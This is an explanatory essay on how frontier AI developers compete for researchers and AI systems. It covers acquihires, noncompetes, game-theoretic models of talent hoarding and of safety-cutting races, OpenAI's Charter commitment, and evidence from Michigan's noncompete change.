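# Competition for AI talent: whether developers should absorb or constrain capable researchers and AI systems

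## The choice a developer faces

Companies that build artificial intelligence compete for the small number of people who know how to build it, and increasingly for capable AI systems. Competition is most intense among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A developer that comes across a capable researcher, team or system can absorb the people or system by hiring, buying or licensing. It can instead try to constrain them, limiting where the people may work or who may use the system without taking either in. It can also do nothing. The choice is partly commercial, because a competitor may acquire whatever the developer passes over. It also affects security, because the same skills may reach a government or criminal group that would use them to do harm.

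Suppose six researchers at a young company have found a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power. They have published the idea, but not the many small adjustments that make it work. In the same week, they receive offers from a frontier developer in California, its closest rival and a firm backed by a foreign state. The frontier developer could use the method and would also like to keep it from the rival, though some of its staff worry more about the foreign-backed firm. It has to decide how much to pay and which of these aims it is paying for.

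Bids of the third kind, or close to it, do occur. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, recruits in the United States for Seed, its model-building team. When a researcher also has an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic, Seed tries to beat it by 50%, according to a person familiar with the team cited in World Journal's *中企在美搶AI頂尖人才 開出薪水「高50%」*.

The market in late 2026 favours the six. According to Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, and only a handful of companies can give them the computing power to do so. Pay talks have reached nine figures. Even so, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes co-founders and prize-winning scientists changing employers within months of one another. Some of them expect their bargaining power to weaken as AI systems take over more of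 the work of improving AI. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might fail to keep key staff, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports, and a source told Axios that the company's chief executive fears newcomers are arriving for the money rather than the mission.

### The options

The simplest form of absorption is to hire the six one by one. A second is the acquihire, in which the developer buys a company mainly to employ its staff and may discontinue its product. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) introduces the practice with Facebook's 2010 purchase of the file-sharing startup Drop.io. Facebook shut the service down and gave Drop.io's chief executive a new job.

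*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) draws on an earlier account by the legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to explain why a buyer would acquire a whole company when its engineers are free to resign. Founders in Silicon Valley gained more prestige by selling a startup than by leaving it, and they wanted their investors to get something. Selling also had a tax advantage, since the money an engineer receives for shares counts as a capital gain rather than as pay.

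In a reverse acquihire, a larger company hires a startup's team without buying the startup, which stays legally independent. According to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026), the founders and engineers resign together, the larger company hires them at once, and it then pays what remains of the startup for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Inflection set the pattern.

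Although the buyer mainly wants the people, it also pays for a licence. Hutchinson explains this as a way to avoid lawsuits from investors, who could accuse the founders and directors of abandoning their duties to the company. The licence fee lets the board present the whole arrangement as an ordinary commercial deal. The structure is also fast, because lawyers have no merger agreement to negotiate and the parties behave as if they had no duty to notify the competition authorities and wait.

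An acquihire pays every shareholder in proportion to their holding, while in a reverse acquihire most of the gain goes to the people the buyer hires. Investors who bought late, near the peak valuation, do worse, and the shares of employees left behind often become worthless. The frontier developer in the example also faces a risk, because a non-exclusive licence leaves the startup free to license the same technology to the rival or the foreign firm, although Hutchinson notes that the technology is worth much less without the engineers who made it.

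Constraint works through contracts or law. An employer can ask its staff to sign a noncompete agreement, which bars them from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after they leave. Two employers can make a no-poach agreement, a promise not to recruit each other's staff. A government can restrict what people may share abroad or whom they may work for. The frontier developer has few of these tools because it has never employed the six and has no contract with them. It would need help from their current employer or a government to constrain them.

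A developer has similar options for an AI system, but they work differently. It can buy the company that owns the system, license the system from its owner, or buy the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. If the developer already controls the system, it can keep the weights private, choose its customers and forbid certain uses. It can also leave the system where it is.

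### What people carry that papers do not

Nobody would need to hire the six if their paper contained everything they knew. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) explains why papers fall short, using a distinction from the sociology of science. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody can. Iran's engineers, for example, had plentiful information about centrifuges and all the materials, yet many of their machines flew apart. It took them some time to discover that technicians were assembling the parts without gloves, and that a trace of sweat from their hands was enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 times a minute.

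Much of the evidence on this point comes from nuclear history. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts that physicists in the 1930s could read all about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but could not build one without someone who had done it before. Merle Tuve, among the best experimenters of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers had every document from the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so lack of experience may not fully explain the failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took the argument furthest, claiming that if designers stopped work and trained no successors,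 the weapons would in an important sense become uninvented.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which commercial firms also gained technological know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that had a lot of it.

According to Dennis, a rival programme that lacks tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but it probably does not stop. Know-how also gets built into equipment over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

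In AI the delay may be short. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that inside access to a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their estimate is of the value to an outside safety researcher, so it does not apply directly to a competitor. They also doubt that the companies hold many important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind. They add that two months could matter much more if AI research speeds up sharply.

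Some of the value belongs to the group rather than to any one member. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) followed American inventors whose co-inventor died early. Eight years later, the survivors' earnings were 4% lower and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The effect came from close-knit teams, and the value of a collaboration grew with the time people had spent working together. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye) found that after a bankruptcy, inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. A developer that wants the method would therefore do better to hire all six than the two most famous.

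### Why a person is not like a model

Unlike AI systems, people can quit and cannot be owned or copied, and these differences affect the developer's choice.

Because staff can quit, a developer that hires the six keeps them only as long as they choose to stay. Benkert and colleagues give a less obvious reason why ownership matters. Suppose a company buys a technology to keep it from a competitor that could make better use of it. Both companies can still gain if the owner sells the competitor a licence. A company that hires a researcher for the same purpose has no property right to sell. It can only try to stop the researcher from leaving, and meanwhile the work that the researcher would have done better elsewhere does not happen. Economists call this talent hoarding.

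Employing a researcher full time keeps them from working for a rival, but a model is harder to withhold because it can be copied and run in thousands of places at once. Licensing a model gives a developer use of it but doesn't stop rivals from using it too, unless the licence is exclusive. Owning the model outright keeps it from rivals only if the weights are secure, since a stolen copy works as well as the original. A rival can also reproduce some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs.

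The line between researchers and AI systems is less firm than it was. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) describes how human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked a model's replies, which put their judgement into a product that people far outside the laboratory could use. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that learn from experts' decisions and then put the underlying know-how into words. If methods like these work for AI research itself, a developer could keep part of what a researcher knows after the researcher leaves, but it would also have to guard that captured knowledge.

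### The case for and against taking people in

Supporters of absorption say it puts scarce people where they can do the most. A large developer has the computing power, capital and organisation that a startup lacks, and Fridman grants that absorption deals can bring better products to market, raise salaries and help people move. Supporters also argue on security grounds that someone will employ these researchers, and that a developer that takes safety seriously is a better employer than a careless competitor or a hostile state.

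Critics reply that each deal leaves fewer independent employers. That can give the remaining ones monopsony power, the ability to hold pay down because workers have few other places to go. New companies find it harder to recruit, and people grow wary of joining a startup whose founders may leave without them. If a developer hires researchers mainly to keep them from rivals, their skills may go to waste. Hiring people also gives them access to sensitive information. Anthropic warned investors that attackers might seek jobs there under false identities or put pressure on its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company hired 33 people for counter-espionage posts in 2026, up from nine in 2024, according to CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*.

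### Weighing one option against another

These considerations fit into one sum. Measured against leaving the team alone, the value of absorbing it is

**own gain + (chance × denial value) − price − friction − harm of concentration**

Own gain is what the developer can do with the team. Denial value is what the developer gains by keeping the team from a rival or hostile actor, called the feared user. The chance is the probability that the team would otherwise have gone to the feared user. Friction covers legal work, delay and the difficulty of integrating newcomers. The harm of concentration is the damage done when the most capable people, models and computing power gather in a few organisations.

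The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The six are worth 60 to the frontier developer, and keeping them from the foreign firm is worth 200. Absorbing them has a price of 90, plus 10 for friction and 20 for the harm of concentration. Constraint, if a government were willing to impose it, would bring the developer no direct gain, cost 30 in all and succeed six times in ten.

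| Chance that the team would have gone to the foreign firm | Absorb | Constrain | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +40 | +30 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| 10% | −40 | −18 | 0 |

The team is the same in every row. The developer should buy it at 50%, but would lose 40 million on the same purchase at 10%.

A developer's interest can also differ from everyone else's, because the harm of concentration falls mostly on other people. A developer that ignores this harm breaks even at a chance of 20%, while the full calculation breaks even only at 30%, so between those two points the deal benefits the developer but is bad overall. It also matters who the feared user is, since keeping a team from a hostile state may benefit the public, whereas keeping it from a commercial rival may benefit only the company that does it. These figures assume that the six stay. If hiring them kept them from the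 foreign firm only three times in four, the full calculation would break even at 40%.

Fear is an unreliable way to estimate how likely researchers are to join a rival. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments expected its unemployed weapons scientists to sell their skills to states such as Libya and North Korea. Carrigan reports that this mass exodus never happened, although many did emigrate to the West. Chinese AI companies now recruit in California, but World Journal reports that many researchers prefer to stay with American firms even when the Chinese offer is high. Some do leave, however. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* describes a research vice-president who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in 2025 and an OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent the same year.

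The number of bidders matters too. The six have three offers. If they rank the foreign firm's last, they will go to the rival when the frontier developer withdraws. The developer may still have good reason to outbid the rival, but it cannot count the 200 million for keeping them from the foreign firm.

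## Formal models of hiring to weaken rivals and of racing

The calculation for the six researchers used a fixed chance that another company would hire them. In reality, that company is also weighing whether to hire them, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In game theory, a modeller specifies who can act and in what order, what each player knows and what each outcome is worth to them, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Such a model can show whether a sensible company would ever hire people to weaken a competitor, and which facts that depends on, but not how often companies really do so.

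### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

In Benkert and colleagues' model of talent hoarding, revised in 2025, two equal firms compete in one market and a startup works in another. The startup could never have become a competitor, which rules out the usual suspicion about acquisitions, that a large company is buying a small one to bury its product. Any waste therefore has to come from where the people end up.

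The startup's team may be a good or a poor match for a buyer. A firm learns how good its own match is by getting to know the team, but knows only the probability that the team would suit the other firm. A good match earns the buyer more than the buyer and the startup made separately, while a poor match earns it less. The other firm loses in both cases, and loses more when the match is good, because it then faces a stronger competitor. Some invented figures fit these assumptions:

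| Outcome | Buyer's profit, before paying for the startup | Other firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Good-match firm buys | 14 | 6 |
| Poor-match firm buys | 11 | 9 |
| Nobody buys | 10 for each firm, and 2 for the startup | |

Firm A finds the startup first and can make an offer. If no deal follows, firm B can make one offer, and then the game ends. The owner accepts any offer of at least 2, which is what the startup is worth on its own.

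B moves last, so it has nobody to keep the team from and buys only if the match is good. A good match earns it 14 − 2 = 12, more than the 10 it makes by staying out, while a poor match would earn it only 11 − 2 = 9. A can work this out in advance. With a good match, A buys for the same reason B would. With a poor match, A makes 9 by buying. If it passes, it makes 10 when B is also a poor match and 6 when B is a good one, an average of 10 minus 4 times the chance that B is a good match. A therefore does better to buy once that chance exceeds one quarter.

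On its own, the purchase loses money, because A pays 2 for an extra profit of 1. A accepts this certain loss of 1 to avoid the risk of losing 4, much like paying an insurance premium. In the earlier sum, own gain is 1, the price is 2 and the denial value is 4. The team produces less at A than it would have at the startup, and much less than it would have at B if B was the good match.

The general threshold for the chance that B is a good match is

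**(startup's worth + profit with no deal − poor-match buyer's profit) ÷ (profit with no deal − profit after the rival's good-match purchase)**

Here the threshold is (2 + 10 − 11) ÷ (10 − 6), or one quarter. It is lower when the startup costs less or when the rival could do more damage with the team.

Benkert and colleagues still don't recommend a ban, because customers lose the startup's product but can gain from a more efficient buyer. Suppose customers get a benefit worth 10 with no deal, 12 after a good-match purchase and 9 after a poor one. When the chance of a good match is below 25%, only good-match firms buy, and customers gain. Above 33%, poor-match firms buy too, but good matches are common enough to make up for them. A ban would help customers only when the chance is between 25% and 33%, and a regulator is unlikely to know it that precisely.

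### When hoarding stops paying

The outcome depends heavily on A finding the team first. Suppose both firms bid at once, and both know that A is the poor match and B the good one. A would pay up to 5, the difference between earning 11 with the team and 6 if B gets it. B would also pay up to 5, the difference between earning 14 with the team and 9 if A gets it, so the two firms tie. If a good-match buyer earned 15 rather than 14, B would pay up to 6 and win, and the team would go where it is most useful. Benkert and colleagues expect the better match to win in standard models where firms sell much the same product. The poor match could still win where each firm has many loyal customers.

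The six researchers received three offers in one week, so their situation is closer to the simultaneous case. Hoarding would have been easier some months earlier, before they published, if just one developer had known what they were working on.

Hoarding is also harder when the startup can bargain, because its owner will hold out for more than 2, knowing that a good-match B might pay more later. In the original figures, a good-match purchase creates a surplus of 2, since the buyer and startup make 14 together and 12 separately. If the owner can claim half of that surplus, A's threshold rises from 25% to 33%. If the owner can claim all of it, the threshold rises to 50%. A defensive purchase also makes less sense if B may never enter the market. If B has an even chance of entering, and the team is still worth an extra 1 to A, the threshold also doubles, from 25% to 50%.

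Hoarding disappears when there are a great many competitors, because one stronger competitor barely reduces any other firm's profit. But it does not decline steadily as firms are added. In one of the paper's examples, hoarding is more common with three firms than with two, because the third firm is another possible good match for A to worry about. A dominant firm facing a challenger is the most likely to hoard. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so it looks more like these cases than like a crowded market.

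The waste lasts because A can't license a team to B the way it could license technology. If the startup consisted entirely of technology and a good-match buyer earned 15, an exclusive licence would raise the two firms' joint profit from 20 (11 + 9) to 21 (15 + 6), and they could share the gain. Most startups have both people and technology, which makes hoarding slightly more common because B's payment for the technology helps cover the cost of keeping the people. If technology made up half of the startup's value, A's threshold would fall from 25% to 23.5%.

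A can also buy a minority stake that lets it block a sale to B. This costs less than buying the whole company, and the startup continues its work, so each deal wastes less. However, firms make more of these deals.

In the model, a hoarder also hires more people in good times. When a downturn hits the whole industry, it lets the team go because it can guess that its rival no longer has a use for them either. Benkert and colleagues suggest that hoarding made the technology layoffs of 2022 larger. Their evidence is mostly the opinion of industry commentators, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

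Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues at Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, doubt in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (2025) that the model describes AI. They argue that the pressure to innovate makes a poorly matched buyer unlikely, and they question whether a company in a fast-changing field could keep skilled people it underuses. The first point has some force, because a frontier developer has far more computing power than a startup and almost any team might produce more there than on its own. The purchase would then pay for itself, and A would need no defensive motive. The team could still end up with the second-best employer because A bought it first. In PYMNTS's *Acquihires* (2025), Benkert and his co-authors call for closer scrutiny of AI deals, arguing that elite teams are scarce and hiring increasingly resembles acquisition.

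### Buying the employer instead of hiring the worker

Firm A never considers simply offering the team jobs. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) start from that omission in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, asking why a buyer that wants only the people would pay the startup's shareholders. They find the usual answers unsatisfying because companies regularly hire whole teams without buying the employer, buyers break up more than a fifth of the teams they acquire, and the legality of the tax advantage is questionable. They suggest instead that the purchase removes the buyer's main competitor for the workers.

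Suppose a worker would produce 10 at the buyer and 9 at the startup. She also likes working at the startup, perhaps because she believes in its mission or enjoys being essential to a small company. That is worth 3 to her, and she loses it if she moves. Neither company can pay her less than 2.

If the buyer tries to hire her directly, it has to beat a startup that can pay her up to 9 and offers another 3 in enjoyment. That would take a wage of 12, but she is worth only 10 to the buyer, so the attempt fails. It still raises her pay, because to match an offer of 10 the startup has to pay her 7 on top of the 3 in enjoyment.

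Now suppose the buyer makes an offer for the startup instead. In the basic version of the model, a buyer whose offer is refused goes away. The owners could then keep the worker at the minimum wage of 2 and make a profit of 7, so they will sell for 7. After the sale nobody else is bidding for her, so the buyer pays her 2 and spends 9 in total on work worth 10.

| | Worker | Startup's owners | Buyer | Total |
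|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buyer appears | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Buyer tries to hire her directly | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Buyer acquires the startup | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

The worker ends up worse off than if the buyer had never appeared, although a second employer would normally raise her pay. The buyer has gained monopsony power over her. Her move adds 1 to production but takes 3 from enjoyment, so the total falls by 2. Neither the owners nor the buyer has any reason to count that loss of enjoyment.

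Even when the worker's move would make the parties better off overall, the buyer prefers to buy the startup rather than hire her directly. If she would produce 13 at the buyer, a direct offer of 12 would succeed and leave the buyer 1. Buying the startup for 7 and paying her 2 would leave the buyer 4.

The assumption that a rejected buyer goes away seems odd, since the buyer could easily start poaching. Bar-Isaac and colleagues show that this possibility leaves the worker's employer worse off. In the original example, the owners would expect a refusal to start a bidding war that left them a profit of only 2, so a buyer with all the bargaining power could get the company for 2 and keep 6. The buyer might even acquire a startup whose worker would be less productive after the move. Suppose the worker gets no special enjoyment from the startup and would produce 9 there but only 8 at the buyer.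 A bidding war would leave the owners 1, so they sell for 1, and the buyer keeps 5 after paying the minimum wage. A small startup cannot put the same pressure on a large company. If the owners can bargain too, and the worker is far more valuable to the buyer than to the startup, the buyer may go back to hiring directly.

Team size also matters. If the company has six workers, each like the one in the first example, it costs 42. Each worker brings the buyer 8 after wages, so a buyer that can use all six makes 48, for a gain of 6. A buyer with room for only five makes 40 and would lose 2 on the purchase. The model therefore predicts that acquihires will mostly involve small companies, which fits an earlier count of 98 technology acquihires that averaged about six workers per deal.

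The argument is weakest where workers have other offers. If there were a third employer where the worker in the first example would produce 8, the buyer would still have to pay her 8 to keep her after buying the startup. The startup could have kept her for 5, because she likes it there, so its owners would want 4 to sell. The buyer would spend 12 in total on work worth 10. With these figures, the purchase is profitable only if her best outside offer is below 3.

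Caminade and colleagues make the same objection without a formal model, and they cite evidence that AI specialists have other offers. The European Commission has called the market for AI talent dynamic, and a survey by Japan's competition authority found that these specialists were not concentrated in a few companies. The six researchers are well protected because they have three bidders. The model better describes their less famous colleagues, who may have one serious alternative or none. Shares in the startup would help those colleagues only if they carried a right to veto the sale.

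Bar-Isaac and colleagues point out that a second possible buyer gives firm A its reason to hoard in one model of startup purchases, but makes buying a company to hold down pay less attractive in the other. The two motives are therefore unlikely to be strong in the same deal.

In PYMNTS's *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025), Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke extend their argument to reverse acquihires, where buying out the investors through the licence fee may be cheaper than competing for the staff. Hutchinson describes most of the gain from these deals as going to the people the buyer hires, which fits the argument poorly. The argument better fits the employees left behind with worthless shares, whose employer is no longer a serious competitor for staff.

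### A race in which care costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on accidents, which profit models leave out. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, teams do not care which of them succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

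When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.5. The runner-up could just beat that by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would then succeed only one time in five, which is worth 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds four times in ten, and the runner-up values each success at 0.5, which is also worth 0.2. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, which is the capability gap divided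 by enmity (0.2 ÷ 0.5), and the risk of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster across all the capabilities the teams might have. More enmity always raises this risk, and more teams or more knowledge usually raise it too. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, cause a disaster half the time, compared with 67% if they know every team's. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Knowledge can add risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that skimping on safety would decide the race, while a team without this information can't tell.

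Additional teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. In general, though, the authors advise encouraging groups to merge.

### What hiring does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues do not model hiring, but it is easy to add to their formula. The extension here assumes that people who move take their share of their team's capability with them. The table starts from the same leader and runner-up, with enmity still at 0.5.

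| Move | Leader | Runner-up | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader hires people worth 0.10 from the runner-up | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Runner-up hires people worth 0.05 from the leader | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Runner-up hires people worth 0.10 from the leader | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

In the model, the race becomes safer when the leader hires from the runner-up and more dangerous when the runner-up hires from the leader. Hiring from the other team changes the lead by twice as much as hiring the same people from a university, because one team loses what the other gains. The danger is highest when the teams are level. If the runner-up hired people worth 0.20 from the leader, the two would swap places and the risk would return to 60%.

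A third team complicates the advice to merge, because the risk in this version of the model depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the third team has a capability of 0.6. If the runner-up closes down, the leader's nearest rival is 0.3 behind, and the risk falls from 60% to 40%. If the runner-up instead takes over the third team and rises to 0.8, the risk goes up to 80%, even though the race has one fewer team.

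How a leader hires could matter as much as whom it hires. If aggressive poaching made the teams more hostile and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, a lead of 0.4 would produce a safety level of only 0.4. The risk would return to 60%, cancelling the whole benefit of the hire. New staff also know roughly what their former employer can do, and in this model such knowledge usually increases the danger.

These results rest on generous assumptions about the leader. In the model, the leader turns any extra lead into caution. Accidents are the only possible harm, so the model leaves out the risk that the winner misuses its power.

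*Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI developer is safe as long as its capability stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level. A developer in a race reaches each new capability sooner, so it has less time for safety research beforehand. A lead helps only if the developer is willing to use it to slow down. A leader that hired away its rival's best people and then kept going at full speed would gain nothing in safety.

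### Later models and an experiment

*AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised an early objection that a system may need some safety to be useful at all, so a team that cuts corners may also damage its own product. That would make the race less dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues feared, at least for faults that show up early.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes the case in which teams know each other's capabilities and adds a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the losers expect to share in the winner's success, they have less reason to take risks to overtake it. This resembles reducing enmity in the original model. It suggests that a leader worried about a close rival could use a windfall clause instead of hiring the rival's staff.

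In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds. Careful teams pay a cost and move at normal speed, while careless teams move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Any careless team can suffer this setback during the race, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's precautions matter, and a careless team does no harm if it loses. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a game similar to the 2019 one to study how the pattern of who competes with whom affects the outcome, but its risk of disaster depends on how often the winning teams skipped precautions.

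The difference matters for absorption because a company that loses its best people falls behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' position in the race and their opponent's behaviour both affected whether they chose unsafe development. If real companies respond the same way, a leader that hires away its rival's best people may become more careful itself but make the rival more reckless, so total risk could rise or fall. The experiment is weak evidence for this because its races were short and stylised, the risks fell only on the player who took them, and the researchers found the main patterns through exploratory analysis rather than preregistered tests.

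Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further by assuming that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It has reason to go too fast because it bears only part of the risk it creates and wants the commercial prize for arriving early.

Gan studies the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures, as illustrations, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule set one pace for all three labs, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, but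 the share depends on the assumptions. If the risk at full speed were 25%, for example, this competition would account for a little under half of the difference.

Gan's results support mergers more firmly than those of Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's model, each lab generally races harder when there are more labs. Even in a variant where each lab slows down as others join, the combined risk rises in the cases Gan calculates. This supports absorbing a whole competing lab, but it is much less relevant to hiring a few people from one, because that leaves the number of labs unchanged.

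The two models disagree about what happens when labs are level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that is the most dangerous situation, while Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every finding immediately. The results differ because two level teams in the older model can each win by taking one more risk, whereas Gan's labs share everything, so none can get ahead. Job moves spread knowledge late and unevenly, so they probably bring labs closer together without removing the prize for being first. If so, the older model is the better guide to poaching.

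Whether it is safer for teams to know about their rivals is also disputed. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safer, but the two results may be compatible because they describe different situations. Teams that choose their precautions once, without any agreement, may take more care if they cannot see how close the race is, while teams trying to hold back together need to see that the others are doing so.

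### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI has promised to do roughly what the racing model implies a runner-up should do. In its 2018 Charter (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents), the company expresses concern about a late-stage race that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

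In an example where OpenAI is the runner-up, its capability is 0.7, the leader's is 0.9 and a third team's is 0.6. If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. If OpenAI also lends people who add 0.1 to the leader's capability, the risk falls to 20%.

Stopping would even benefit the runner-up, which was going to lose anyway and is better off with a safer winner. The outcome is worth 0.2 to the runner-up if it keeps competing and 0.3 if it stops. But the leader has to believe the promise to stop. Once the leader has slowed down to a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could return to the race, win with a safety level just under 0.4, and get an outcome worth almost 0.4. A leader that foresees this will not slow down, so the promise works only if something holds the runner-up to it.

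The commitment survived OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The group, which criticised the conversion, regards this as an important concession. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company. The attorneys general could take action if OpenAI disregarded its agreements with them. It is unclear how they would enforce this clause, because OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious, shared its values and was close to success.

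In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that he accepted that OpenAI might at some point need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. This is looser than OpenAI's earlier promise to stop work and assist a competitor. By June, OpenAI (2026) was presenting the five principles as the guide to how it builds AI and approaches public policy. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain what it had done to prepare to keep it.

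In OpenAI's most recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay proposes shared standards under which every lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, so that careful labs would not fall behind careless ones. In Gan's model, this approach works better than a promise by a single company. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that covers them all.

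## Natural experiments on restricting job moves

OpenAI's promise would restrain OpenAI itself, but employers more often try to restrain their staff. Economists have had decades to measure the results. They can use natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a change in the law, alters the rules for one group of people but not for a similar group. Comparing companies that use noncompete agreements with companies that don't is less reliable, because employers with valuable secrets are more likely to ask for them and probably differ in other ways too.

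Most of these studies compare changes rather than levels. Suppose 10% of inventors in one state switch employers each year, against 12% in other states. The state then makes noncompetes enforceable, and a few years later the figures are 11% and 15%. The rate rose by 3 percentage points in the other states, so without the new law it would probably have reached 13% in this state. The law's estimated effect is therefore a fall of 2 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that, without the law, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

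### Michigan's accident and Hawaii's ban

Michigan refused to enforce noncompetes from 1905 until 1985, according to CBS News. The legislature then passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute, apparently without realising that this would also end the ban on noncompetes. Conditions in the job market therefore probably did not prompt the change, which makes it useful as a natural experiment.

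*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used US patent records to track inventors' job moves. A patent names the inventor and usually the company that owns the invention, so a move shows up when the same person patents for a new employer. After Michigan stopped barring noncompetes, its inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that kept the ban. The effect was stronger for people with firm-specific skills and for specialists in narrow technical fields. The study adjusted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy, but it misses anyone who moved and never patented again.

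The 8% average includes inventors who never signed a noncompete. If a third of them had signed, and the change did not affect the rest, moves among the signers fell by about 24%. The example of the six researchers assumed a much higher success rate for constraint, six in ten. If constraint succeeded only 24% of the time, and there was an even chance that the team would otherwise go to the foreign firm, it would lose 6 million instead of gaining 30 million. An employer that went to court over one particular researcher would probably do better than this average.

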